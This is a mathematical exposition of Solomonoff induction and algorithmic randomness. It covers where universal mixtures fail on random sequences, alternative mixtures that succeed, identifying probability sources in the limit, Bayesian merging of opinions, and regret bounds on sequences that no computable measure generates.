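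This version could still be true if M converged on the bits that occur and failed only on those that do not. Lattimore and Hutter's main theorem rules that out too. They assume, for contradiction, that M's probability for the correct bit approaches 1/2 on α, and remove half of ν's contribution from M. Since ν gives too little probability to 1s, the reduced mixture gives too much to certain 1s, in particular those followed by a 0. A program can use this bias to reconstruct α from two other sequences. One consists almost entirely of 0s. The other is a copy of α with enough 0s changed to 1s that, at arbitrarily late points, the share of 1s exceeds one half by a fixed amount. Both are compressible, so α would be too, which contradicts its randomness.

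Some universal semimeasures are not mixtures of this kind, and Lattimore and Hutter left open whether one of them succeeds on every random sequence.

These theorems concern the fair coin. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction*, Saarinen's 2025 master's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, extends them to every computable measure μ whose conditional probabilities lie between ε and 1 − ε, for some fixed ε above 0. A coin that lands 1 with probability 0.9 and a Markov chain that repeats its last bit with probability 0.8 both meet this condition. Laplace's rule does not, because its predictions approach 0 or 1 on some sequences. The proofs follow the earlier ones but use a new α, which continues with a 0 whenever M assigns the extended string at most the probability that μ assigns it.

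For each such measure, Saarinen shows that some universal M fails on the bits that occur. One step of the explicit construction uses a lower limit on a ratio where it needs an upper limit, but the boundedness condition supplies the upper limit too, since it keeps the ratio below 1/ε². The thesis extends only the easier version of the result, about both possible bits, to every universal mixture. It leaves open whether every universal mixture fails on the bits that occur.

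Saarinen suggests trying to remove the boundedness condition, but it cannot be removed entirely. If a measure puts all its probability on one computable sequence, only that sequence is random for the measure, and M succeeds on it.

### Two mixtures that succeed

Hutter and Muchnik also found predictors that converge on every random sequence. The first, D, mixes only the computable measures. If νᵢ is the ith semimeasure on M's list, then

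$$D(x)=\sum_{i\,:\,\nu_i\text{ is a measure}} i^{-6}\,2^{-i}\,\nu_i(x),$$

scaled up so that the weights add up to 1. For every computable μ, D's predictions converge to μ's on every sequence that is random for μ.

The gambler's strategy explains why D succeeds where M fails. She can compute the ratio of each computable measure to μ and would profit if it kept oscillating, so on a random sequence each ratio converges. The weights fall so quickly that measures far down the list contribute too little to keep the sum oscillating, so the ratio of D to μ converges too. Hutter and Muchnik's proof uses a different argument and also bounds the total error, but the bound is exponential in the sequence's randomness deficiency and doubly exponential in the complexity of μ.

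D cannot be approximated from below, because no program can pick out the measures on M's list, and Hutter and Muchnik conjecture that D is not even limit computable. *An anytime algorithm for mixing the computable measures*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a mixture of the computable measures with different weights, whose predictions are limit computable, like M's. One way to get such a mixture is to replace the missing answers of any program that stops answering with fair coin probabilities. Every program then defines a computable measure, and an approximation can use the coin probabilities for a program that has not yet answered and correct them if it does. The post argues that the existence of such a mixture weakens the case for M as the canonical prior.

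The second predictor, W, can again be approximated from below because it admits some semimeasures that are nearly measures. Hutter and Muchnik call its hypotheses *quasimeasures*. A quasimeasure is either a measure or a function that, for some n, starts with a total probability above 1 − 1/n, behaves like a measure up to length n, and gives every longer string probability 0. A program can list them by cutting off each semimeasure on M's list at a length where its strings still have nearly full probability, then moving the cut-off outward when better estimates allow. A true measure is never cut off permanently. If the ν of the counterexample has a total probability of 0.70, W uses it for only the first three bits. On a random sequence, the hypotheses that are not measures eventually drop out or become negligible, and W's predictions converge to D's.

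W is not universal, because it does not dominate every lower semicomputable semimeasure. For every k, there is a string on which W's total loss exceeds M's by more than k bits. For D, Hutter and Muchnik construct a single infinite sequence on which D's loss after n bits exceeds M's by at least √n − log₂ n bits, up to a constant. Ignoring the constant, this is about 87 bits when n = 10,000. The sequence is not random for any computable measure, so D's guarantee does not cover it.

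| Predictor | A program can approximate it from below | Dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure | Converges on every random sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | no | yes |
| W | yes | no | yes |

Judged by the known bounds, D and W also learn more slowly than M. Their weights give a regret bound of about 1,060 bits against the measure in position 1,000 on the list, while M's bound is about 20 bits plus a constant. Nobody has found a rate at which W's predictions approach D's.

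### Success on every 2-random sequence

M succeeds on every sequence that is 2-random, meaning random even against tests that can use a halting oracle. With that oracle, a program can compute M to any precision, because it can check whether the approximation to M(x) from below ever exceeds a given number q. A gambler with the oracle can therefore recognise a low ratio as well as a high one.

Solomonoff's theorem turns this into a proof. Let S be M's total squared error on a sequence,

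$$S(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\big(M(1\mid x_{<t})-\mu(1\mid x_{<t})\big)^2 .$$

By the theorem, the average of S over the sequences that μ generates is at most B = ½K(μ) ln 2. Since S is never negative, *Markov's inequality* implies that S exceeds 2ᵏB with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. If the probability were higher, these cases alone would push the average above B.

Let list k contain every string on which the total error so far exceeds 2ᵏB. A program with the oracle can produce these lists, and list k has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ, so the lists form a valid test. A sequence with infinite total error begins with a string from every list, so it is not 2-random. The total error is therefore finite on every 2-random sequence, and the individual errors tend to 0. The same argument applies to M's probabilities for a 0. It uses only dominance, so it holds for every universal M, including the M′ that fails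 on α.

The sharper bound for the square roots of the probabilities allows much tighter lists. For a source with a 100-bit program, one can choose the lists so that any sequence avoiding list k has a total error, measured this way, below 69.3 + 1.39k.

Lattimore and Hutter credit Kenshi Miyabe with the proof, published in 2011, that every universal M converges on every 2-random sequence. A weaker level of randomness may also guarantee convergence. All the counterexamples for the fair coin use an α whose digits are limit computable, and no such sequence is weakly 2-random. The counterexamples therefore don't settle whether every universal M converges on every weakly 2-random sequence, and Lattimore and Hutter listed intermediate levels like this one among their unsolved questions. They doubt that the set of sequences on which every universal M succeeds has an elegant description, because it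 also contains sequences that are not random for the fair coin.

### How much the failure matters

The probability that a fair coin produces a sequence on which M fails is 0, so the negative theorems do not affect Solomonoff's bounds on expected error. Finite data cannot reveal such a failure either, because every finite beginning of α is also the beginning of 2-random sequences, on which M's predictions converge.

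Having probability 0 is not by itself a strong reason to dismiss α, since every infinite sequence of coin tosses has probability 0, and α is typical by Martin-Löf's definition. Saarinen notes that if training data represent the source, they could include sequences like α. But Saarinen also calls these sequences adversarial, because their construction uses M itself, and suggests that approximations of M may still suit tasks in which nobody is trying to mislead the learner.

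The link with Ω strengthens that reply. Because α is also a halting probability, a device that kept printing its digits would be solving the halting problem, and few people would call it a fair coin. That description fits α only for observers limited to programs without an oracle, and such programs cannot compute M's predictions.

Computable predictors avoid this problem. If a computable measure dominates μ, its predictions converge on every sequence that is random for μ, because the gambler can compute the ratio between the two measures. But no computable predictor dominates every computable μ. *Rate of Convergence of Computable Predictions* (Miyabe, 2025) starts from this limit, ranks computable predictors by dominance, and studies how fast the higher-ranked ones converge.

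M hardly fails even on α when judged by log loss. Its total loss stays within a constant of the fair coin's, because it loses on some bits what it gains by giving other, correct bits too much probability. The failure matters to someone who needs each probability to be accurate, for example to decide whether to accept a bet at given odds. M′ gives many of the 0s in α a probability of at least 2/3, while the coin gives them 1/2, and no amount of data from α corrects this.

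## Naming the source, and agreement between different priors

The universal predictor forecasts well without identifying the true hypothesis. Scientists usually want to name the source too, for example by stating a coin's exact bias, but a program that can predict a source may be unable to name it. People who start from different priors want to know whether their beliefs will converge as they see the same data.

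### Identification in the limit

In the 1960s, E. M. Gold proposed a standard of success for programs that learn languages. After each piece of data, the learner guesses a program. It *identifies* the source *in the limit* if it eventually outputs one correct program and never changes it. Nobody needs to know when the last change has happened. *Identification of Probabilities* (Vitányi and Chater, 2017) compares this to directions that say to turn right at the last intersection, without saying which intersection is last.

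Gold proved that no computable learner identifies every computable sequence. A learner can succeed on a narrower class if some program can list a program for each sequence in the class, with every listed program halting on every input. The learner guesses the first listed program that fits the data so far. The same condition is enough for Bārzdiņš's next-bit guessers to succeed.

With a random source, it is less clear what counts as a correct guess, because several measures can fit the same sequence. Suppose one machine tosses a fair coin forever. A second machine tosses a fair coin once to decide whether to print 0s forever or imitate the first machine. The second machine gives every string at least half the probability that the first does, so any sequence that is random for the first is also random for the second, and no data from the first can rule out the second. The learner's task is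 therefore to name some computable measure for which the sequence is Martin-Löf random. If the candidates are all coins, only one can fit, because its bias must equal the long-run frequency of 1s.

Two measures that fit the same sequence may make different predictions. In an example like one of Vitányi and Chater's, one measure gives probability 1 to endless 0s, while another gives them probability 1/2 and gives the other half to a thousand 0s followed by endless 1s. The sequence 000… is random for both, but after a thousand 0s, the first measure gives another 0 probability 1 and the second gives it probability 1/2. Vitányi and Chater conclude that no reliable predictor exists in general when bits depend on earlier ones. In the long run, however, the next-bit predictions of two computable measures that fit the same sequence eventually agree, by the earlier argument about a gambler who profits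 from endless swings, though nobody can say in general how soon.

### Sources that a program can name

Vitányi and Chater prove that a learner can identify the source of its data if some program can list either programs for all the candidates or everything that is not a candidate. If the data are independent draws from one of the candidate distributions, their learner identifies that distribution with probability 1. The same holds for Markov chains with stable long-run frequencies.

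For independent draws, the learner names the first candidate whose probabilities all lie within √(ln n / n) of the frequencies observed after n draws. Suppose the candidates are the coins with rational biases, in the order 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, and the true bias is 3/4. After 100 tosses with 75 ones, the margin is 0.21, so the learner names 2/3. After 10,000 tosses with 7,500 ones, the margin is 0.03 and the learner names 3/4.

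The margin shrinks slowly enough to keep the true candidate. By a standard inequality, the chance that the frequency of 1s after n tosses differs from the true bias by more than the margin is at most 2/n². These chances have a finite sum, so with probability 1 the difference exceeds the margin only finitely often. Every wrong candidate ahead of the true one eventually falls outside the margin for good.

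Vitányi and Chater were interested in how children learn language. Gold pointed out that a learner who guesses too large a language will never hear a sentence that contradicts the guess. But if sentences are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the absence of a sentence that should be common is evidence against the guess. Vitányi and Chater's theorem covers, for example, grammars whose rules have rational probabilities.

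When bits may depend on earlier bits, frequencies are not enough, so the learner uses randomness deficiency instead. The list must now contain every candidate infinitely often. After n bits, the learner names the candidate at the earliest position i for which the deficiency found so far is less than i. A measure that fits the sequence has finite deficiency, so one of its copies is at a position higher than that deficiency. For any other measure, the deficiency found so far grows without bound and eventually exceeds the position of any given copy. If the sequence is random for some candidate, the learner therefore settles on a measure that fits.

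In an earlier version of the work, Vitányi and Chater claimed this for all computable measures. They had tried to extract those measures from the list of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, which no program can do.

### Why no program can name every computable coin

Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2017) showed in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard* that the earlier claim is false, even for coins. For any probability δ above 0, no learner succeeds with probability at least δ on every coin with a computable bias. This holds even though their standard of success is lenient, letting the learner change its guess forever as long as the data's deficiency for each measure it names eventually stays below some constant.

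Estimating the bias is easy compared with finding a finite program that produces all its digits. Ten thousand tosses are usually enough to estimate it to within 0.01. Barmpalias, Fang and Stephan (2018), in *Equivalences between learning of data and probability distributions, and their applications*, note that a program can calculate the bias to any precision from the infinite sequence if it also receives an upper bound on the sequence's deficiency.

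The proof relies on changes in bias that are too small to notice. Suppose a learner names a bias of exactly 1/2 after 1,000 fair tosses. If the bias were 0.5000001 instead, the probability of every string of 1,000 tosses would change by at most about 0.02%. The learner would therefore be almost exactly as likely to name 1/2, but it would be wrong. If it later corrects itself, a still smaller change in bias can make the new guess wrong too.

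To turn this into a proof, suppose that some learner succeeds with probability at least 10% on every computable coin. The learner makes a *late error* at level N if, after N or more bits, it names a measure for which the sequence has a deficiency above N. A program can confirm such an error after finitely many bits. We can choose N and an interval of biases to keep the probability of late errors low throughout the interval. Suppose, for illustration, that the limit to how low we can keep it is 30%.

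1. For some interval and some N, the probability of a late error is at most 30.5% at every bias in the interval.
2. No smaller interval or higher level brings this probability below 29.5% throughout. A program can therefore choose ever smaller intervals that close in on a computable bias at which, with probability at least 29.5%, late errors occur at every level.
3. At this bias, the learner also succeeds on at least 10% of sequences, by assumption. After some number K of bits, it has named a measure on nearly all of them. There are only finitely many strings of K bits, so it has named only finitely many measures.
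4. Now change the bias so slightly that the strings of K bits keep nearly the same probabilities, and choose a value that none of these measures fits. Such values exist arbitrarily close by, because any one measure can fit only countably many biases. The successes become late errors, which brings their probability to about 39.5%. This contradicts step 1.

This argument does not apply to rational biases, because the bias in step 2 need not be rational. It applies to many other classes of measures, including some in which each bit depends on many earlier ones.

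Bienvenu and colleagues also prove a positive result under an even more lenient standard, which drops the constant bound on deficiency. A single program works for every sequence that is random for some computable measure. As it reads the sequence, it names measures, and from some point on the sequence is random for each measure it names, though the measures may keep changing forever.

The construction of such measures starts with a learner that has a halting oracle. The learner scores each candidate by adding the complexity of its position on the list to the deficiency found so far, and it names the candidate with the lowest score. Its choice eventually settles on a measure for which the sequence is random. Without the oracle, the choice is only limit computable, so an ordinary program combines the successive guesses into one measure. The program discards any two candidates that give different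 probabilities to the same string, and it calculates the probabilities for each successive length from a candidate that has survived so far. Beyond some length, all survivors agree with the correct choice. The combined measure then gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the correct measure's probability, so the sequence is random for it too.

That length may far exceed the data seen so far, so a measure the agent names after seeing a million bits may predict the next million badly. A guarantee that the measure fits the whole infinite sequence is therefore weak for anyone who wants to use it now.

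### Learning measures and learning sequences

Gold's theorem about computable sequences and the theorem about coins are closely related. Barmpalias and colleagues prove that a learner can identify a class of computable coins exactly when a learner can identify the class of their biases, written as sequences of binary digits. A learner that has only noisy tosses can therefore do as much as one given the digits directly. The equivalence extends to other one-parameter families if the possible parameters form a suitable closed set and measures with different parameters share no random sequences.

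Results about sequences therefore carry over to coins. In 1975, for example, Lenore and Manuel Blum showed that two classes of sequences may each be learnable while their union is not. Likewise, two classes of coins may each have a learning method even though no single method works for both.

The equivalence also extends to how much extra computing power learners need. *Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit* (Barmpalias and Stephan, 2017) shows that an oracle makes it possible to identify all computable measures if and only if it can compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable function. Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum had found the same condition for computable sequences in 1991. The learner can use such a function to set deadlines for programs. A program that always answers will eventually meet every deadline, so the learner can come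 to ignore programs that get stuck, which will eventually miss them all. The halting oracle can compute such a function.

Barmpalias and Stephan obtain an oracle-free *partial learner* for all computable measures. On any sequence that is random for one of these measures, the learner outputs one correct program infinitely often and every other program only finitely often. Its user cannot tell at any finite stage which program is the one output infinitely often.

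### When opinions merge

Bayesians with different priors need not name the same program to agree. Their probabilities only have to become close. A prior ν *merges* with a prior μ if, with probability 1 according to μ,

$$\sup_A\big|\nu(A\mid x_{1:n})-\mu(A\mid x_{1:n})\big|\;\to\;0,$$

where A ranges over all events. This requires more than agreement about the next bit, because A may concern the whole infinite future, such as the long-run frequency of 1s.

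David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that ν merges with μ if μ is *absolutely continuous* with respect to ν, meaning that every event with positive probability under μ also has positive probability under ν. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer later proved that this condition is also necessary.

Zaffora Blando, in *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness*, illustrates the condition with coins. Suppose Ann is certain that a coin is fair. Ben gives that hypothesis a weight of 1/4 and puts the other 3/4 on the coin landing 1 with probability 2/3. Cara is certain of the second hypothesis. The table shows their beliefs when exactly half of the tosses land 1.

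| Tosses | Ben's weight on the fair coin | Ben's probability of a 1 next | Largest disagreement between Ann and Ben | Largest disagreement between Ann and Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.750 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.520 | 0.580 | 0.480 | 1 |
| 50 | 0.864 | 0.523 | 0.136 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.992 | 0.501 | 0.008 | 1 |

Ann and Ben disagree most about whether two thirds of all bits will be 1s in the long run. Ann gives that outcome probability 0, while Ben gives it the weight he still places on the biased coin. Ann and Cara disagree completely about the same event. No finite data can change either one's mind, though both follow Bayes's rule and consider every finite string possible.

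Merging can also hold in only one direction. For example, Ann is certain that Ben will come to agree with her, but Ben initially assigns probability 3/4 to the coin being biased and Ann never recognising it. If two people mix the same list of measures with different positive weights, merging holds in both directions, because an event with positive probability under one mixture has positive probability under some measure on the list, and hence under the other mixture.

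### Agreement about which sequences are random

Zaffora Blando proved that if μ and ν are computable priors, and every sequence that is Martin-Löf random for μ is also Martin-Löf random for ν, then ν merges with μ. Bienvenu and Merkle had already proved the main step, that this condition implies absolute continuity.

To see why, suppose that absolute continuity fails, so that some event has probability above q > 0 under μ but probability 0 under ν. For each n, there is a finite list of strings with total probability above q under μ but below 2⁻ⁿ under ν. A program can find these lists by searching, because both priors are computable. The sequences that begin with strings from infinitely many of the lists fail a Martin-Löf test for ν. But these sequences have total probability at least q under μ, so some of them are random for μ.

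In the example, every sequence that is random for Ann's prior is random for Ben's, because Ben gives each string at least a quarter of the probability that Ann does. No sequence is random for both Ann's prior and Cara's, because the two priors require different long-run frequencies. Zaffora Blando interprets agreement about random sequences as agreement about the large-scale regularities of nature, since a random sequence must obey every statistical law that a program can test in the required way.

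Agreement about Schnorr random sequences also guarantees merging, and agreement about weakly 2-random sequences is equivalent to it. Agreement about weakly 1-random sequences does not guarantee merging. Weak 1-randomness is so weak that a sequence can satisfy it without even having the right long-run frequencies.

### Choosing a prior by what would be surprising

Someone who cannot say what her prior is may still know which data would surprise her. In *Testing for Priors*, Lopez-Wild proposes starting from these judgements. The person writes a program that produces a sequence of lists of increasingly surprising strings, as in a Martin-Löf test but without specifying a measure. She then keeps the priors for which this is a valid test, meaning that list k has probability at most 2⁻ᵏ for every k, and chooses one of them or a mixture. A program can eventually rule out any computable prior that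 violates one of these limits, but it may never be able to confirm that a prior satisfies them all.

Suppose the earlier pattern of matching pairs would surprise her. If list k contains the strings of k matching pairs, only the fair coin passes, because any other coin produces a matching pair with probability above 1/2. If list k contains the strings of 4k matching pairs, every coin with a bias between 0.09 and 0.91 passes. The same infinite sequences surprise her under both tests, but different coins pass, so the method also depends on how quickly her surprise grows, which is a judgement about probabilities.

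Lopez-Wild also claims that some computable prior is compatible with every such test, but this is false. Suppose every list in a test contains the strings on list 1 of the universal test for a fair coin. A compatible prior must then give all these strings probability 0. If such a prior were computable, a program could build a computable sequence by repeatedly adding a bit that keeps the probability positive, and this sequence would never begin with a listed string. But every computable sequence fails the universal test, so this one must begin with a listed string.

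When a program can list a family of compatible computable priors, their mixture merges with each member. Lopez-Wild proves that a sequence is random for the mixture exactly when it is random for at least one member. The weights are still a matter of choice, and Lopez-Wild concedes that this brings back the old dispute between subjective and objective Bayesians.

One can object that agreement about randomness presupposes most of the agreement it is supposed to explain. Absolute continuity has critics, including the philosopher John Earman, and agreement about which sequences are Martin-Löf random is an even stronger condition, since some computable priors merge without it. But by Kalai and Lehrer's converse, anyone who wants full merging must assume at least absolute continuity. Sharing one of Lopez-Wild's tests assumes much less and does not guarantee merging. The fair coin and the coin that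 lands 1 nine times in ten both pass the test with 4k matching pairs, yet two people, each certain of a different one of these coins, will disagree forever.

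## Sequences that no computable measure generates

Solomonoff's theorem assumes that some computable measure generates the data. When none does, M's regret against every computable predictor still stays bounded, but its predictions can be nearly perfect or no better than coin tosses, depending on the sequence.

### A coin with an uncomputable bias

Suppose a coin lands 1 with a probability θ that no program can calculate. The coin's measure is not on M's list, but Laplace's rule is. A string x with k ones among n bits is one of $\binom{n}{k}$ such strings. The coin gives each of them the same probability, and these probabilities add up to at most 1, so the coin gives x at most $1/\binom{n}{k}$. Laplace's rule gives x exactly $1/\big((n+1)\binom{n}{k}\big)$. Its regret against the coin is therefore at most

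$$\log_2(n+1)$$

bits, which is about 10 bits over 1,000 tosses and 20 bits over a million. M falls behind Laplace's rule by at most a constant, so its regret against the coin is at most log₂(n + 1) bits plus that constant. This holds for every bias and every series of tosses.

The expected regret is about half as large. Hutter gives a formula for sources with d continuous parameters, in which the expected regret grows like (d/2) log₂ n. For Laplace's rule on a nearly fair coin, the formula gives about 4.7 bits over 1,000 tosses.

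As in the proof of Solomonoff's theorem, a limit on regret also limits the error in the probabilities. If a 100-bit program describes Laplace's rule, M's probabilities are off by more than 0.1 on average at most about 4,200 times in the first million tosses. This limit grows with the number of tosses, unlike the limit for a computable bias, which is fixed for the whole infinite sequence. But the growth is so slow that the share of tosses with such an error tends to 0.

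For almost every bias, M's predictions also converge to θ. Laplace's measure describes a source that picks θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and then tosses a coin with that bias forever. This measure is computable, so when the source generates the data, M's predictions approach those of Laplace's rule with probability 1, which in turn approach θ. The biases for which M could fail with positive probability therefore have a total length of 0. This argument does not establish whether M's predictions converge to θ for any particular uncomputable bias.

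### The halting list and the digits of Ω

No program can print the sequence whose nth bit is 1 if program n halts and 0 if it runs forever. But if exactly m of the first n programs halt, the numbers n and m are enough to recover the first n bits. Someone who knows both numbers can run all n programs in parallel until m of them have halted, and then she knows that the others never will.

M's total loss on a string is at most the string's Kolmogorov complexity plus a constant, because a program that prints the string contributes to M. n and m take about log₂ n bits each, so M's total loss on the first n answers is at most 2 log₂ n bits plus smaller terms.

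For n = 2²⁰ = 1,048,576, the description of n takes only about 9 bits and the count at most 21. M therefore loses at most about 30 bits, plus a constant, on more than a million answers. It loses at least one bit each time it gives the correct answer a probability of one half or less, so it makes at most about 30 such poor predictions, plus the constant. M gives positive probability to an individual infinite sequence only if that sequence is computable. The list is not computable, so M's total loss grows without limit, but the share of poor predictions tends to 0.

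None of this lets anyone solve the halting problem, because nobody can compute M's predictions, or the count m for every n.

The number Ω, the probability that a random program halts, encodes similar information in fewer digits. Its first 20 binary digits determine which of the roughly two million strings of up to 20 bits are halting programs. Yet M cannot learn to predict the digits of Ω. Because Ω is random for the fair coin, M's total loss on the first n digits is within a constant of n bits. By dominance, every predictor that a program can approximate from below also loses at least n bits minus a constant. M therefore loses about a million bits on the first million digits of Ω, compared with a few dozen on a million halting answers.

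### An adversary that knows M

Suppose the adversary in Putnam's argument plays against M, always producing the bit to which M assigns the lower probability. Each of these probabilities is at most one half, so M's total log loss on the first n symbols is at least n bits.

By log loss, however, no other predictor on M's list does much better. M never gives a prefix of the adversary's sequence more probability than the fair coin does, so it loses at least n bits on the first n symbols. Its regret against a semimeasure ν is at most K(ν) bits, so ν loses at least n − K(ν) bits, while always predicting one half loses exactly n. The same bound on M's probabilities makes the sequence random for the fair coin, like Hutter and Muchnik's α.

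The result is different if forecasters have to name a bit instead of giving probabilities. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out that a forecaster who always names the bit M favours will be wrong every time. Always naming 0 will be right about half the time, because half the bits of a random sequence are 0s in the long run. Under log loss, a forecaster can hedge by giving both bits a probability near one half, but a forecaster who must name one bit cannot. They reply that such a sequence does not seem natural, because constructing it requires M's uncomputable probabilities.

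The adversary's sequence and Ω are random for a computable measure, the fair coin. For almost every bias θ, tosses of a coin with that bias are random for Laplace's measure with probability 1. Other sequences are random for no computable measure. Such a sequence can be constructed with the two-player game used earlier to define meagre sets. The second player works through every pair of a computable measure μ and a number k. For each pair, she adds bits that each have μ-probability at most 0.51, given the bits before them, until the sequence so far begins with a string on list k of the universal test for μ. This must happen eventually, because a program could continue in the same way forever, and the resulting computable sequence would have μ-probability 0, so it would fail the test. The final sequence fails the universal test for every computable measure.

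On such a sequence, M's lead over each computable predictor exceeds any given number of bits at some point, but this does not guarantee that M's own loss is small.

### Rules that cover only some of the bits

Some sequences follow a simple rule in some places and are unpredictable in others. Suppose each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. People would soon learn to predict the even bits. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, compare predicting these bits to classifying images of written characters. A simple rule may connect each image with its label even if no computable measure describes the source of the images.

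The regret bound does not guarantee that M learns the copying rule. A predictor that gives each odd bit a probability of one half, and is certain that the next bit will copy it, loses n bits on n pairs. M therefore loses at most n bits plus a constant. If M lost at least n bits on the odd positions, it could lose at most the constant on the even ones and would have to learn the rule. But M may predict the odd bits better than chance, and each bit of loss it avoids there allows one more on the even positions.

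Lattimore and colleagues prove that for some choices of the odd bits, M's probability for the correct even bit fails to approach 1. They also prove that M does learn the rule if its probabilities for the two possible next bits are rescaled to add up to 1, as Solomonoff proposed. This second result covers any computable rule that, after each string, either predicts the next bit or makes no prediction. If such a rule predicts infinitely many bits of a sequence and is always right, the rescaled probabilities for those bits approach 1, whatever the other bits are.

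The proof compares the wrong next bit with the correct one. Let x be the data just before the rule names a bit.

1. Take any program that prints x followed by the wrong bit. This is the first point at which its output contradicts the rule, so one can modify the program to stop there without telling it how long x is.
2. M's probability for x followed by the wrong bit is therefore at most a constant times the probability that a random self-delimiting program prints exactly this string and halts.
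3. Flipping the last bit of the string changes the second probability by at most a constant factor.
4. Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky proved in 2010 that on every infinite sequence, the probability that a random program prints the first n bits and halts becomes negligible compared with M's probability for those bits. The wrong bit's probability therefore becomes negligible compared with the correct bit's.

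M's original probability for the wrong bit is never higher than the rescaled one, so it also tends to 0. When M fails to learn the rule without rescaling, the probability it assigns to the data ending therefore does not tend to 0. Someone who predicts whichever bit M favours would still make only finitely many mistakes on the even bits, so the failure matters only to someone who uses the probabilities themselves.

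The last step of the proof gives no rate, so the theorem, unlike Solomonoff's, does not bound the number of errors. In *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, Kusum (2026) obtains such a bound for a different idealised predictor.

The rule has to return an answer only for the prefixes of the actual sequence, not for every possible string. For example, suppose the data consist of programs that halt, each followed by the first bit of its output. The rule "run the program" would run forever on programs that don't halt, but the data contain none, so the rescaled M learns it. Lattimore and colleagues suspect that the theorem fails for rules that abstain by running forever.

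### Believing in an uncomputable device

Suppose a stranger claims to have a box that correctly reports whether any given program halts. After enough correct answers, many people would start to believe her. M contains no hypothesis that the box is always right, because a program that described all its answers would solve the halting problem. Wei Dai argues in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* that every formal prior leaves out some possibility of this kind.

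One of his arguments uses Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences. A broader version of Solomonoff induction could give positive weight to every hypothesis such a language can describe, including many uncomputable ones. If an alien claimed to have a device that decides whether any sentence of the language is true, this prior would give the claim probability 0, because the language cannot describe the device. A person would give it a small positive probability. A stronger language could describe the device, but the alien could then claim to have one for the stronger language.

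Dai's other argument is a version of Berry's paradox. For any prior P and any large, easily described number N, let x be the first string to which P gives a probability below 1/N. That phrase is a short description of x, so Dai thinks a prior that favours short descriptions should give x a higher probability than P does. One commenter objected that the phrase does not count as a description for Solomonoff's purposes, because it cannot be used to compute x. Dai answered that unknown physics might let someone build a device that finds x and shows it to us.

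The second argument has little effect on M's forecasts. If N is 2¹⁰⁰⁰, then x is about 1,000 bits long, and M's loss on it exceeds 1,000 bits by at most a constant. A forecaster who always predicts one half loses about the same. Knowing the short phrase does not help anyone predict the bits of x unless they can also find x.

Defenders of M can answer the whole objection with the optimality defence, which treats M's hypotheses as methods of prediction rather than as possible worlds. Someone who believes in the halting box can outpredict M by more than a constant only by using a method that no program could follow. She can believe that the box is right and still not know its answer for the next program. Without any such belief, M loses only about 30 bits plus a constant on the first million answers.

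A believer might instead use the box to predict other events. If it prints the digits of Ω, she cannot predict them, but she can use the digits she has seen to work out which short programs halt. If mathematicians later settle some of these cases, she will have predicted their results. But her method is a computation on past data, so M's regret against it is bounded too. The theorem about partial rules also applies, because her method always returns an answer when the digits are correct, though it might run forever if they were false. By that stronger result, if the halting results appear at positions that a program can identify, the rescaled M's probabilities for them approach 1, however unpredictable the data in between.

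This reply doesn't fully answer Dai's objection. M gives probability 0 to the claim that the box will print the digits of Ω forever, while the believer's probability for it may approach 1 as evidence accumulates. Their opinions about the infinite future never merge, even if they forecast each next bit almost equally well. Dai asks whether an AI that approximates Solomonoff induction could do as well as any other agent without holding beliefs that people would consider correct. For forecasts scored by log loss, the regret bound implies that the ideal predictor could do as well as any computable rival, up to a constant, even without such beliefs. But someone prepared to believe in an uncomputable box has little reason to assume that every forecaster is computable.

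### Regret from an information vantage point

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a regret bound that also applies to uncomputable rivals. They start from *no free lunch* theorems, which show that no learner beats chance on most possible problems. Suppose a function gives one of 19 values to each of 19 inputs, and a learner has seen its values at three of them. These observations fit 19¹⁶ functions, and at any other input, each of the 19 values occurs in exactly one nineteenth of them. Experience with earlier problems does not help, because the same counting applies to learning which functions to expect. Every successful learner must therefore begin with some preference among hypotheses.

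Ebtekar and colleagues propose preferring the methods that are most accessible to us. How accessible a method is depends on the information we already have. Someone with only a bare computer needs the full text of *Hamlet*, perhaps compressed, to specify the play. Someone with an internet connection needs only a short command that downloads it, and someone who knows the play by heart needs only the title. They call everything a forecaster already has her *information vantage point*.

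Formally, the vantage point is an infinite string of bits q that a universal machine can consult. Let M^q(x) be the probability that the machine's output begins with x when it runs a random program with access to q. A rival predictor μₚ is given by a string p, which may be infinite and may contain any amount of stored data. The information that p holds about x beyond what is in q is

$$I_q(p:x)=\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)},$$

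where M^(p,q) can consult both strings. This is the number of bits by which the universal predictor's loss on x would fall if it could also consult p. For every p, q and x, the theorem states that

$$\text{regret of } M^q \text{ against } \mu_p \text{ on } x\;\le\; I_q(p:x)+c,$$

where the constant c depends only on the universal machine.

The proof uses the fact that a universal predictor with access to p can simulate μₚ, so M^p(x) is at least a fixed fraction of μₚ(x). Adding access to q lowers the predictor's probability for x by at most another constant factor. Therefore μₚ(x)/M^q(x) is at most a constant times M^(p,q)(x)/M^q(x), and the logarithm of the second ratio is the information.

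For example, let x be the results of 1,000 coin tosses, and suppose q contains no information about x. A rival that has stored the first 300 results and predicts one half for the rest loses 700 bits, while M^q loses about 1,000. The difference comes from the rival's roughly 300 bits of information about x. If the rival had instead stored a million unrelated tosses, the usual bound, which depends on the rival's complexity, would allow M^q a regret of about a million bits. The new bound would allow little more than the constant, because those tosses contain almost no information about x.

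The theorem makes no assumption about where x comes from. On the sequence built to defeat M, a rival that has stored the first n bits can lose nothing while M loses at least n, but this rival also holds about n bits of information. The theorem shows that a rival can beat M by more than a constant only through information about the data, and not, for example, through a better prior chosen without such information. The bound may still seem close to a restatement, because the theorem defines a rival's knowledge by how much it would help a universal predictor.

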